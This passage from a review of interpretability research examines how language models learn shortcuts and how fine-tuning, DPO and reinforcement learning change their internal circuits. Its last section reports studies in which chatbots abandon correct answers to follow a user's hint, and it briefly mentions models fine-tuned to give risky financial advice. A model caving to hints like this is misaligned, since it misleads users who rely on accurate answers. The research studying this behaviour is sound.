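The three-head experiment shows that the general solution depends on these heads, but not that it uses the same output from them as the shortcut does. One head could write two different things to the residual stream. Path patching from the three heads to later ones could test this, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace a full circuit. Some heads in the core also hinder generalisation. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1%, but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.8 points.

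Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a BERT fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora. Eight heads appeared in all of its subnetworks, and five of them also belonged to the MNLI core. Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowered accuracy on the non-duplicates in PAWS from 14.8% to 3.3%. Since the two models shared only their pretraining, the overlap suggests that the word-matching heads came from pretraining. Looking for them in BERT before fine-tuning would test this directly.

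Removing a single head had smaller effects in other models. In RoBERTa, the largest was a drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 73.9% on prepositional phrases. In GPT-2, removing one of the heads common to its subnetworks lowered accuracy on the "if" sentences from 47.4% to 34.5%, while removing another raised it to 57.6%. GPT-2 may have learned shallow cues for both labels.

All of these models have fewer than 130 million parameters, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn against applying their results to models with 7 billion or more. The search also used coarse components and never removed an MLP layer, so the shallow and general solutions could still use separate neurons inside those layers.

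### Masks over individual weights

Finer masks seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) searched for masks over the individual weights of a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way. When they used HANS examples in the search, they found subnetworks that scored nearly 100% on HANS and lost little accuracy on MNLI, even with 70% of the weights removed. This suggests that the biased model already contained a nearly unbiased one.

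But choosing which of 84 million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. Liu and colleagues also got very high HANS scores from masks on a BERT that they had not fine-tuned, so the search can evidently construct a solution as well as find one that already exists. When they searched using only MNLI data and the standard loss, the masks improved HANS accuracy only slightly.

The same doubt applies to Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a small translation model from scratch, then used examples of unfamiliar sentence structures to search for subnetworks that could translate them. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 91.4% on one structure and from 0.0% to 57.0% on another. The intact model may have had a hidden ability to translate the second structure, or the search may have created it. Kumon and Yanaka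 also erased syntactic information from the subnetwork for the first structure. Its accuracy usually fell to almost zero, but some results showed that even this subnetwork, selected for generalising, relied partly on a shallow, non-syntactic solution that the model had learned early in training.

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, searched for pruning masks without using HANS examples. They reduced the influence of training examples that a deliberately weak model could answer, which probably contain a shortcut. Their masks raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 62.0% to 68.7%, while pruning without this adjustment reached 64.2%. Their masks also lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9%.

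Their masks removed weights most heavily from the attention blocks and the early layers, where Bhaskar and colleagues found the heads that BERT needed. The findings are compatible because a head can lose many of its weights and still match words. Removing selected weights may therefore be safer than removing whole heads, though the gain was modest.

### When the cue is useful to the general solution

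BERT and the GPT-2 review classifier may differ because their shortcuts rely on different cues. An actor's name doesn't help a model work out a critic's opinion, so there is little reason for the shortcut and the general solution to share components. Matching words, by contrast, is a sensible first step in working out whether one sentence entails another, although word overlap alone doesn't determine the answer.

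Experiments with unrelated cues fit this explanation. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on data in which the cue and the correct rule depended on different parts of the input. Separate groups of neurons learned the cue and the rule. When the cue was strongly correlated with the label, its neurons remained even after the network had fully learned the rule, so the general solution did not have to eliminate the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the weight on the cue's neurons and improved accuracy where cue and rule disagreed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar separation in a network trained on coloured digits. Of the 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, three were enough to identify the digit, and a different one was enough to identify the colour.

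Competition and sharing can also occur together. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled characters, one of which always matched it. The network first learned to find the matching character and copy its label. Later it switched to remembering which of the two labels had belonged to that character in training. During the switch, the first layer changed its function but the second hardly changed. Singh and colleagues found that copying could emerge quickly only because the slower strategy, remembering, was helping to form the second layer, which both strategies used.

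A general solution may also take over the shortcut's components. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the largest number and the sum were both odd or both even. All the networks learned this cue early, and 23 of the 30 with two layers and two heads per layer later learned the correct rule. By the end of training, those 23 directed an average of 22% of their attention to the largest number, compared with 62% for the other seven.

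In a variant where the cue was the first number, Chou and Hoang switched off attention. This raised accuracy on conflicts by 42 points in one-layer networks that had stayed with the shortcut, but lowered it by an average of 28 points in two-layer networks that had learned the rule. The size of the drop varied widely between networks, and most of the other evidence about the mechanism is correlational. Still, the results suggest that removing a component can help at one stage of training and hurt at another.

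All of these networks started from random weights. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) found that later learning in a language model can build on components from earlier training. The researchers first trained a model on an artificial language in which every bracket has a partner but pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]". They used the pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues to identify the half of the model's attention heads that mattered most, then trained the whole model on ordinary text. Those heads still accounted for much of the model's performance afterwards, while the other half performed poorly alone.

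### Larger models

No published study seems to have repeated Bhaskar and colleagues' full experiment on a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters. The closest studies look for sound and faulty components in models that were not fine-tuned on a narrow task, and most find that the faulty components can be removed or outweighed.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters predict the number of closing brackets needed in computer code. They projected each component's output onto the possible answers to see which one it made most likely. A single attention head in CodeLlama 7B was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. Most components were reliable only for some inputs, and errors occurred when the unreliable ones outweighed the others. Amplifying the reliable components raised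 some models' accuracy on the harder cases from 0% to around 100%.

Removing attention components has also helped with other tasks. Language models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", even though "cannot" makes them favour that answer less. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that ablating some attention modules largely restored the expected preference, and traces the bias towards the wrong answer to pretraining. For problems with many reasoning steps, *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) finds that disabling a single head can correct a wrong prediction without disrupting correct ones.

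Strengthening the intended computation has improved accuracy on HANS only slightly so far. In Gemma 3 1B, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the output of several attention heads that process syntax by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

These results make competition plausible in larger models, but they do not rule out a shared core. Rai, Moran and colleagues examined only each component's direct contribution to the output. Two late heads that favour different answers may still depend on the same early head, as the shortcut and the general solution apparently do in BERT. To find out, researchers would have to remove the early heads as well and test whether the sound late heads still work.

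## Circuits compared before and after supervised fine-tuning

Bhaskar and colleagues did not examine BERT before fine-tuning, but other researchers have compared networks before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network to imitate examples. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One study found that fine-tuning strengthens a network's existing circuit, another that it preserves old abilities and adds a thin transformation on top, and a third that it forms a new circuit. The studies used very different tasks and different criteria for what counts as a new circuit.

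### Keeping track of objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies *entity tracking*, the ability to remember the information a text gives about each of several things. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple", and picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

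Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, gets 66% of these prompts right. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, does about as well. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reach 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes. Goat-7B's developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B on the same data without LoRA.

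Path patching revealed the circuit in Llama-7B, which consists of 72 attention heads in four groups that work in sequence. The first group operates at the earlier mention of the box in question and collects information about that part of the list. The second operates at the final mention of the box and determines the right object's position in the list. The third copies this position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name.

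To test whether the middle groups of heads carry a position, Prakash and colleagues ran a prompt that asked about the third box in its list, then copied these heads' activations into a prompt that asked about the first box in its own list. The model then often named the object in the second prompt's third box, as it should if the heads carry a position. The same heads had the same function in all the fine-tuned versions.

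Prakash and colleagues then kept only the 72 heads, along with all MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head with its average. They repeated this with a circuit of 175 heads that they had found in Goat-7B:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads | Goat-7B's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
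| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Random sets of heads scored between 0% and 2%, so the old circuit still accounts for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. Llama-7B's own weights, restricted to the heads that matter in Goat-7B, scored 77% (top right), which recovers 11 of the 16 points that fine-tuning gained. The original model probably had much of the ability already, but other heads interfered with it.

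Prakash and colleagues invented *cross-model activation patching* to locate the improvement. They ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the last group, which fetches the object's name, raised Llama-7B's performance to the fine-tuned model's level. This doesn't prove that those heads improved, because their output also depends on earlier computation in the network. Copying the group that passes on the position also helped considerably, so part of the gain arises before the last step.

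Transplanting activations from the fine-tuned model into the original works only if both models represent the information in a similar way. In the debate about elephants, Newgas and Bushnaq disagreed about what happens when new circuits read a different direction from old ones. On this task, any drift in the representations was too small to stop the original model from using the transplanted activations.

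This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen an intermediate computation instead of bypassing it. But the arithmetic problems used for fine-tuning contained no questions about boxes, so a shortcut for answering such questions would not have reduced the training loss. The result might have been different if the training data had contained a cue that predicted the answer.

### A wrapper around an old ability

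Jain, Kirk and colleagues added such a cue in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They used small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. Some had weights written by a program called Tracr to carry out a given algorithm. Others were trained on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a network to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. Fine-tuning strings with a shortcut cue had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could count the *a*'s and add one. The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning strings that contained the cue (0%, 50%, 80% or 100%) and the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about *b* (0.1%, 10% or 30%).

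When pretraining had included few questions about *b*, the fine-tuned network usually gave the right answer only if the cue was present. It seemed to count the *a*'s and add one. For a string with three *a*'s, this gives 4, which is correct if there are four *b*'s but wrong if there are six.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If $f(x)$ is the result of the pretrained ability, the fine-tuned network computes

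$$g\big(f(x)\big), \qquad \text{here with } g(n)=n+1$$

This is the thin transformation described in the first section. If the explanation is right, removing $g$ should make the network count *a*'s again. When fine-tuning used one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell accordingly. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons for their effect on counting *a*'s, so the search could have created the ability, as with the masks in BERT. But removing so few neurons is unlikely to build a counting mechanism. In most settings, a linear probe could also still decode the number of *a*'s from the activations.

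They also tested *reverse fine-tuning*, which trains the network on its original task again. A network that still has the old ability should relearn the task faster than a network without it. The fine-tuned networks relearned to count *a*'s within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had covered *b* well, and in about 3,000 when it had not. A comparison network pretrained to count *b*'s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

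However, the ability that came back was counting *a*'s, which is part of the shortcut, so a network taking the shortcut would be expected to keep it. The shortcut skips counting *b*'s, and networks that had rarely needed to do this in pretraining had little of this ability for the shortcut to bypass. Networks with more practice at counting *b*'s learned to count them with or without the cue, as long as some fine-tuning strings lacked the cue. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a strong intermediate result can outweigh the cue and exceptions keep training the network to use that result.

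An experiment with stories is a better test of whether an unused ability survives. Jain and colleagues pretrained small language models to write simple stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. Probes could still detect the feature in the activations. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, between 44% and 88% of the models' stories had a twist, depending on the fine-tuning method and learning rate. A control model pretrained on stories without twists reached 31%.

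These percentages are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth and so each was probably measured on about 16 stories. Some models were also still writing many twists before the reverse fine-tuning began. The training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell rapidly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level that the control models never reached.

At the higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, networks with little practice at counting *b*'s could learn to do it properly, provided the cue had exceptions. But the higher rate also made the number of *a*'s harder for a probe to read in these networks, so training fast enough to build a missing ability can damage an old one. In the networks whose weights Tracr had written, attention stayed on the *a*'s at the low learning rate. It shifted only when Jain and colleagues combined the higher rate with data that never contained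 the cue.

### Arithmetic that the original model gets wrong

Llama-7B could already solve most of the box problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that developers more often fine-tune models for tasks the models do badly. They chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, mostly gets wrong. Fine-tuning all its weights raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction, from 16% to 92% on number sequences and from 32% to 100% on linear functions.

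Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA and analysed its circuits at successive checkpoints. They used a fast approximation of patching to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, then kept the top 5%. Even before fine-tuning, these circuits reproduced most of the model's behaviour, because a circuit only has to match the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The study therefore compares a circuit that mostly fails at the task before fine-tuning with one that mostly succeeds afterwards.

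To measure change, Wang and colleagues counted the components that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, and did the same for connections. They averaged each count and divided it by the number of components or connections in the first circuit. Connections changed two to three times as much as components. Most of the connections that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by rewiring existing components.

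A bypass would require fine-tuning to change the connections between components. Suppose a review classifier has one component that recognises an actor's name and another that represents the critic's opinion. Fine-tuning could connect the name to the answer and disconnect the opinion, leaving both components in place. Researchers who compared only the components would see no difference.

But useful learning also requires new connections. To add numbers correctly, for example, a model may have to connect a carried digit to the answer for the first time. Wang and colleagues did not identify the intermediate results that their circuits compute, and they tested accuracy on new problems of the same kinds, not on problems where a shortcut would fail. The new connections could therefore be part of a better algorithm, a shortcut or both.

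Their measure also makes connections look less stable than components. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so if fine-tuning replaces nine of a component's ten connections, the component still counts as unchanged. A connection close to the 5% cutoff can also drop out after a tiny change in its score, and if it later returns, the measure counts both changes.

Still, some of the changes were more than noise. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with more trainable LoRA weights in the five layers where the connections had changed most. This produced 82.7% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2% and 81.7%. The extra weights were evidently more useful in the layers that had changed most, but this doesn't tell us what the new connections compute.

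### How much circuit overlap can show

Circuits can differ even when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D and more text, the model sees A B C again and has to predict D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data, then extracted 75 circuits.

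Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but they worked about equally well on both kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Even repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency returned different circuits, because some connections are redundant and small differences in the input can change which ones the search selects.

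Their tests can detect real differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In the six networks where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function. Researchers who compare checkpoints could use this approach and test whether the connections found before fine-tuning still work afterwards, as Prakash and colleagues did with attention heads.

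Different computations can also have similar circuits, so similarity between circuits doesn't establish that they compute the same thing. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that overlap was a poor guide to whether the circuits were interchangeable. Median overlap, measured as the number of connections shared by both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked for the other variant and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

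Even unrelated tasks can have circuits that share most of their components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, from five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they used the same approximation method as Wang and colleagues, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

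The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.23.

In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared were whole MLP layers, which probably do work that almost any task needs. When Li and Subramani instead looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But these circuits varied greatly between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example also belonged to the circuit for its task.

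If the circuits for addition and science questions already share most of their components, a model could start solving a problem in a very different way and still use nearly the same components. This weakens the finding that components mostly stay in the circuit during fine-tuning.

This problem affects Prakash and colleagues' evidence less. Of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit, 54 are in the same group in Goat-7B's circuit, compared with about four expected by chance. Random heads are a weak baseline, because some heads may be useful for almost any task. But Prakash and colleagues also showed two things that overlap alone could not show. The heads do the same job before and after fine-tuning, and their activations from Goat-7B work when inserted into Llama-7B.

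### A shift that hardly depends on the input

Some effects of fine-tuning don't require a new path from any cue. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, to their originals. They had taught 20 of these models false facts, for instance about baking. Other researchers had built the rest to study unusual behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice.

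Minder and colleagues ran both versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\big)$$

This average revealed the subject of the training data, though it should have contained little information about baking if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles baking. When Minder and colleagues amplified the difference and added it to the model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes. An AI agent that could see these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, sending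 each up to 50 prompts, identified it for 39%.

The likely cause is that the training examples all have something in common. If every document is about baking, a constant push towards baking words reduces the error whatever the input. The same could happen in a classifier. If 90% of its training reviews were positive, adding $\ln 9\approx2.2$ to the score for "positive" would match that proportion without using any information from the review.

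To test whether the shift helps on the training data, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, but only along $\bar\delta$. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text got better in two of the three, which suggests overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, they got slightly worse, but replacing other directions also made them slightly worse, so the result is hard to interpret.

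A model with such a shift still uses the review's opinion, so the shift is not a bypass. The model labels a harsh enough review correctly but mislabels a mildly negative one, and these errors can look as if it had stopped using the opinion. Patching between two inputs could easily miss the shift because it is present in both runs, but comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint reveals it.

Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some models, most clearly a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, also learned the intended false facts less well from the mixed data. The broad conversational training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little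 or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for the chatbots that researchers want to understand.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and broad data

Whether fine-tuning has strengthened a circuit or formed a new one depends partly on how the change is described. Goat-7B's circuit has 175 heads, 121 of which do not appear in the same group of Llama-7B's circuit. By Wang and colleagues' measure, applied once to the first and last circuits, this is a 193% change. Prakash and colleagues call it an enhancement because the additional heads do the same jobs as the old ones. Part of the growth comes from their procedure, which started with 90 candidate heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before discarding those that contributed little.

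The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Llama-7B already had a working method for the box problems, which fine-tuning could improve, whereas Pythia-1.4B had no reliable method for most of the arithmetic problems, so fine-tuning had to build one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the effect of initial ability more directly. They followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning on several tasks and added up how much each connection's effect on the output had changed. The total was smaller for tasks the model had mastered beforehand, but the circuit still changed substantially when the model started with 100% accuracy. Connections involving attention heads changed more than those involving MLP layers.

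Broad fine-tuning data may prevent a crude constant bias and still cause extensive rewiring. Mixing in ordinary text nearly eliminated the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found, and the conversations used to train Vicuna-7B left the box circuit almost unchanged. But when Chen and colleagues trained a model on its main task and broader tasks together, the circuit for the main task changed more, probably because the additional tasks compete for the same components.

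It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the learning rate. Jain and colleagues showed in small networks that a higher rate can turn a thin wrapper into a deeper change, but the other studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the rate's effect. The small-network results do show that a developer who fine-tunes at a low learning rate on data with a perfectly predictive cue should expect the old abilities to survive, whether or not the model uses them. The path from option names in Laya also survived fine-tuning, even after the model had learned from the training data to rely more on the descriptions.

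### Predicting the circuit before fine-tuning

Some developers find the components of a model that matter for a task, then fine-tune only those and freeze the rest. This assumes that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits, so the circuit in the original model shows which weights to train. Chen and colleagues tried the method on arithmetic with the 800 most important weight matrices in Mistral-7B. It did better than training all weights, but hardly better than training 800 matrices chosen at random. Accuracy improved considerably when they first fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned version, and then trained only that circuit's matrices in the original model. The original circuit had evidently left out components that the fine-tuned model needed.

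In later work, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the later circuit without doing the full fine-tuning first. They begin with a short trial run on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. This shows which way the weights $\theta$ are starting to move. They then estimate how important each component will be after full fine-tuning:

$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac12\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

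$E$ is the component's effect on the output, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during the trial run, and $K$ is how many times further than the trial run full fine-tuning is likely to go. $S$ measures how quickly the component's effect changes as the weights move. The formula averages this rate at the start and at the projected end, then multiplies the average by the distance. Suppose a component's effect is 0.1 and grows by 0.02 per trial-sized step at first and by 0.04 at the end. After 50 such steps, its estimated effect is $0.1+0.03\times50=1.6$. A component that barely matters in the original model can therefore rank among the most important. Because nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, the method averages over ten values.

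The researchers then trained only the top 20% of Mistral-7B's weights, ranked in different ways:

| How they chose the weights to train | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| By importance in the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| By importance after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| By predicted importance after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On logic problems, importance in the original model was no better a guide than chance. The prediction's advantage over the trial run alone grew as the arithmetic problems became harder, which makes sense if harder problems require larger changes to the weights.

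Both results suggest that the original circuit is a poor predictor of which components a model will use after learning something new. They don't show whether the new circuit is sound. The researchers judged their method by accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks and by how well the model kept its general abilities, and a model that relies on a shortcut can do well on both. If the training data contained a reliable cue, the trial run would probably shift the weights towards using it, and the method would then predict the components that implement the shortcut.

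## Preference training and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning is usually only the first stage in turning a language model into a chatbot. Developers often then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and after that use reinforcement learning. Researchers have looked inside models to see how these later stages affect their handling of toxic text, hints that point to a wrong answer, and mathematics problems they may have memorised.

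### Toxic text in GPT-2

A common way to train on pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Given a preferred continuation $y_+$ of a prompt and a rejected one $y_-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when $y_+$ becomes more likely than it originally was, or $y_-$ less likely.

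Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train the 24-layer GPT-2 medium to write fewer insults and obscenities. Each training pair consisted of a normal and a toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models, the model's automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, so the training carried over to prompts quite unlike Wikipedia.

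To find out what had changed, they treated each MLP layer as a sum over its 4,096 neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i g(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

The better the residual stream $x$ matches a neuron's key vector $k_i$, the more strongly the neuron activates and the more of its value vector $v_i$ it adds to the stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promote swear words or words such as "idiots". Subtracting just one of these value vectors in the last layer lowered the original model's toxicity score to 0.305.

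DPO barely changed these neurons. All the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. The neurons activated less because their input had changed. Suppose the match $k_i\cdot x$ was 2 before training, which gives an activation of about 1.95 in GPT-2. If small changes in earlier layers together lower the match to −0.5, the activation drops to about −0.15, and the neuron no longer promotes its swear words.

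Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many earlier neurons, most of which were inactive on the test prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so any change in its value vector reaches the residual stream with the sign reversed. Most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the overall shift.

Lee and colleagues describe the model's toxic capability as bypassed. The word fits, although here the developers wanted the model to stop using the bypassed component. The route to toxic words came from pretraining, and DPO left it in place. DPO's changes were spread over many layers, unlike the late-layer wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model may explain this difference.

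### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that reduced activation of toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In the original version of each of four models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to those neurons' average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

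The rest came from tiny shifts across the MLP layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons pushed the output less in the toxic direction, while the others pushed it more. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded it in two. This test is lenient because it left out the neurons that shifted towards toxicity. Still, the result makes it unlikely that DPO works by silencing a few neurons, especially in the larger models.

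*MetaSteer* (2026) simplifies further and approximates DPO's effect as adding the same fixed direction to the model's activations for every prompt. This resembles the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning. It is also consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that the shift in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium was similar across prompts. On any of these accounts, DPO changed the balance between existing components.

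### Hints and the heads that carry them

A chatbot that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Many people blame this on training that rewards agreement. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether the components responsible for the switch already exist in pretrained models.

They used four kinds of hint: a suggestion from the user, an invented earlier reply in which the model appears to choose the wrong option, an irrelevant fact about that option, and an example that shows the same question with a wrong answer. For each case in which the model switched from the right option to the hinted one, they patched attention heads at the last prompt position, replacing each head's output with its output on the same question without the hint. They ranked the heads by how many switches each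 reversed alone, then patched the top eight together on other switches.

These eight heads reversed 92% of the held-out switches in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly too high, because Gupta and colleagues had also used a fifth of its test cases to choose the heads. In Qwen2.5 14B the effect was spread across more heads, and eight reversed only 44%.

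Different kinds of hint share heads. When Gupta and colleagues chose heads using only three kinds of hint, patching those heads still reversed 60–98% of the answer switches caused by the fourth kind in the two models they tested. The rest of the network was still processing the hinted prompt, yet the model usually returned to the right answer. The computation behind that answer was therefore still running, and the hint had outweighed it.

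### What the pretrained model already does

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning is harder than it looks, because most pretrained models can barely answer questions in a chatbot's format. A model that gets a question wrong without the hint can't abandon a right answer when the hint appears. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested both versions in plain text. The table gives the share of right answers that each model abandoned for the hinted option, on questions that both versions answered correctly without the hint:

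| Model | Plain text, pretrained | Plain text, fine-tuned | Chat format, pretrained | Chat format, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

Fine-tuning seems to cause hint-following in chat format, but the pretrained models already follow hints in plain text, where fine-tuning made four of the six models tested significantly less likely to do so. The increase in hint-following in OLMo 2 was no longer significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the text the models wrote instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

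They also copied the pretrained model's weights for six of the attention heads into the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had built hint-following into those weights, the copy should have reduced it. In Tülu 3 8B, an open chatbot trained from Llama 3.1 8B, hint-following was 80% before the copy and 81–82% after. The test covered only the weights that form the heads' queries and outputs, and a transplanted head still takes its input from the fine-tuned layers below it. The result therefore rules out those weights as the location of the difference between the models, but doesn't rule out changes elsewhere.

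### How 200 examples activate the heads

Very little training is enough to make a pretrained model follow hints in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. They tested it on questions where Meta's chatbot version of the model follows the hint. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model chose the hinted option on about a fifth of these questions. After fine-tuning, it did so on 86–94% of them, depending on which of three 200-example samples it was trained on. A model trained on 939,000 examples did so on 80%.

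These percentages overstate how often the models gave up a right answer, since they include questions the models could not answer anyway. Without hints, the models trained on 200 examples got only 48–54% of the questions right, against 73% for the model with the larger training set. When they did give up a right answer, however, patching the eight heads from Meta's chatbot reversed the switch in 54–73% of cases. Even training on 200 examples of code produced a similar rise in hint-following, and patching the same heads reversed 37–58% of those switches.

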